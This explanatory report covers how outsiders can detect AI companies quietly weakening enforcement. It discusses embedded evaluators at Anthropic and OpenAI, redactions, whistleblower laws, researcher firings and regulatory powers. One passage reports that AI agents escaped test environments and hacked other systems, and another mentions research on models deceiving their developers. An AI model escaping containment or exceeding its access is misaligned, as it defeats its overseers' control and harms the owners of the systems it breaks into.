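| Rank | Signal | How early | How hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People or computing taken off enforcement | Often months before the harm | Hard, because the company needs accurate payroll and computing records anyway |
| 2 | Exemptions for large customers | When the exemption starts | Fairly hard, because the customer has a copy of the contract |
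| 3 | A cap on cost | Earliest, before enforcement changes at all | Moderate, because the wording can hide it |
| 4 | Sales vetoes and overruled objections | Before each decision takes effect | Moderate with good minutes, easy without them |
| 5 | Higher thresholds | When the setting changes | Easy, unless someone rescores old cases |
| 6 | Backlogs | Late, when abuse may already be getting through | Easy |

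This ranking gives more weight to how hard a sign is to fake than to how early it appears, because a company that knows which signs outsiders watch can manage them, as Meta did with Japanese regulators' searches. Someone who trusted the company's internal documents would rank the cap on cost first.

No single signal proves much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company in five is letting enforcement decay, and that a certain signal appears at 70% of those companies and 30% of the others. Seeing the signal raises the chance of decay from 20% to 37%. Three equally strong, independent signals would raise it to 76%. But one budget cut can shrink a team, lengthen a queue and raise a threshold all at once, so three signals usually raise the chance by less than that.

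Some of the records may not exist. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. If no such body exists, there may be no formal objection to overrule or record.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Tests of a finished model miss most of these signs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how it responds to what they find. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Its reasoning holds up, although it had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do such evaluations itself.

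In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors.

Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may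 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

A larger study followed on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had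 the right to redact any non-public information. That right seems broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, but the study began in August, so older terms may have applied.

When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

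The access was still useful. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was not false on those numbers, but it left out how close the company was to a factor of 2 and how uncertain it was about the estimate.

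In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had read only the public version of the Risk Report would have had much less basis for that judgement.

However, METR was studying the pace of research and the behaviour of the models. None of these reviews set out to examine ban thresholds, exemptions for customers or queues of fraud alerts. The nearest thing to such a review is Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, which will include testing model safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But a safeguard can pass a test and still not run on a large customer's traffic.

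### Tighter terms at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The assessors' terms vary, and OpenAI keeps more control than Anthropic reports keeping.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
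| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, some internal tests and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
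| Further limit on publishing | None announced | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an outside group's access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce embeds and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing and equipment. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people above management will see the full findings.

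*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't allow OpenAI to demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

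Critics object most to the limits on talking with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

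These limits make enforcement decay harder to detect. Messages between colleagues about lost revenue were some of the most revealing evidence about Meta, and an evaluator who saw only test results and monitoring records would have missed them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, even under Anthropic's more generous terms. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The November reports partly answer the complaint about independence, since METR published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's and disclosed how much the company had cut. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can disband its own enforcement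 team can also dismiss the evaluators, although outsiders would at least notice the dismissal.

### What employees and companies must report

Employees see more than any evaluator, but the law protects only some of what they might disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bans materially false statements about how well they follow it.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage severe risks when they report a breach of the law, or a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an employee who found a cap on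 the cost of banning romance scammers probably could not report it as one. A salesperson who saw a dangerous exemption would probably not be protected either, because assessing or managing these risks isn't their job. The protection also doesn't cover giving documents to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about Meta's guardrail.

California law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit but adds no whistleblower protection. Both laws depend on the company noticing the incident. A developer that cut its monitoring in half might discover and report fewer incidents, and its record would seem to improve.

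Company policies can also be better than the way managers apply them. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, from the Associated Press, includes both sides. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the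 job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The messages to METR, the exact policy, and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who shared similar information would help settle the matter. Either way, OpenAI employees now have reason to be careful about what they say to outside evaluators, and the restrictions on conversations with assessors that OpenAI announced five weeks later do little to reassure them.

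Resignations are a weaker signal than people often assume. Suppose a safety team of 100 normally loses 15 people a year. The chance that three or more will leave in any one month is about 13%, so the chance of at least one such month in a year is around 80%. Three departures mean much more on a tiny team, such as the one xAI reportedly had before Grok flooded X. People also leave for higher pay, to join a rival, or because a stock market listing has made them rich.

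A departure is more informative if the person names a specific decision, gives up money to speak about it, or held a role that the company then leaves unfilled. We can infer little from silence, because former employees may have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

### What regulators can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and fine companies that withhold them or supply misleading ones. The Commission could therefore ask for dated records of threshold settings or a list of exempt customers, if it could connect them to a company's duties under the Act.

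The Commission's first big case may instead concern incidents during AI testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web.

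The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in its models.

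The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. That power suits cases of enforcement decay quite well, because a company that publishes a rule and quietly stops applying it may be deceiving its customers. But the FTC can keep what it collects confidential, and an investigation may end in a settlement that reveals very little.

### How these channels compare with those that exposed platforms

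Leaked documents revealed why Meta made its decisions, which no test could have shown, but Reuters did not publish the documents, which dated from 2024, until the end of 2025. Australia used a legal notice to make X disclose staff numbers that the company was unlikely to volunteer, but they took months to reach the public. METR published its main report a week after its work at Anthropic ended. Embedded evaluators are therefore the fastest of these channels, and potentially the best informed, but they are the only one that needs the company's permission.

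A company cannot easily refuse a legal demand, but the regulator has to know what to ask for. Evaluators could help by publishing the names of the records they found useful, even when they can't publish the contents. A regulator could then request the same records from every developer.

A tester could also adapt Horwitz's undercover purchase of scam ads to AI. They could open an ordinary account, buy access through a large reseller, send the same forbidden requests through both, and compare how long each keeps its access. This would test whether the developer treats large customers more leniently, without needing the developer's help. But the tester couldn't tell whether any difference came from a deliberate exemption, a privacy contract or a technical fault.

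### Confidentiality, security and cost

Companies object that openness helps their competitors. White said that the redactions to METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern about training methods but much less convincing for enforcement records, because the number of unread fraud alerts teaches a rival nothing about building a model. Criminals could exploit an exact ban threshold, but a developer could publish an index instead of exact figures. If the index for the alert queue rose from 100 to 180, readers would know that the queue had grown by 80% without learning how many alerts the company can handle.

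Customers have a claim to confidentiality too, and an evaluator who reads flagged conversations may see medical questions or trade secrets. Most of the signals in the table can be checked without reading conversations, since they come from settings, staffing and logs. Checking whether reviewers made the right decisions does require reading some conversations, preferably a small sample with the names removed.

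Every outsider with access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used much of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Working on the developer's premises and equipment, as OpenAI's assessors must, reduces this risk. It also helps the developer watch what the evaluators look at.

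The largest developers can manage the cost. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. A small developer could not afford a similar investment, though it would also have fewer customers and systems to examine.

The source of an evaluator's funding may matter more than the amount. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but nonprofits that rely on donations may struggle to examine many companies at once. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. National banks in the United States pay fees to a federal regulator, which hires the examiners and decides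 what they inspect, so a bank can't dismiss examiners whose questions it dislikes.
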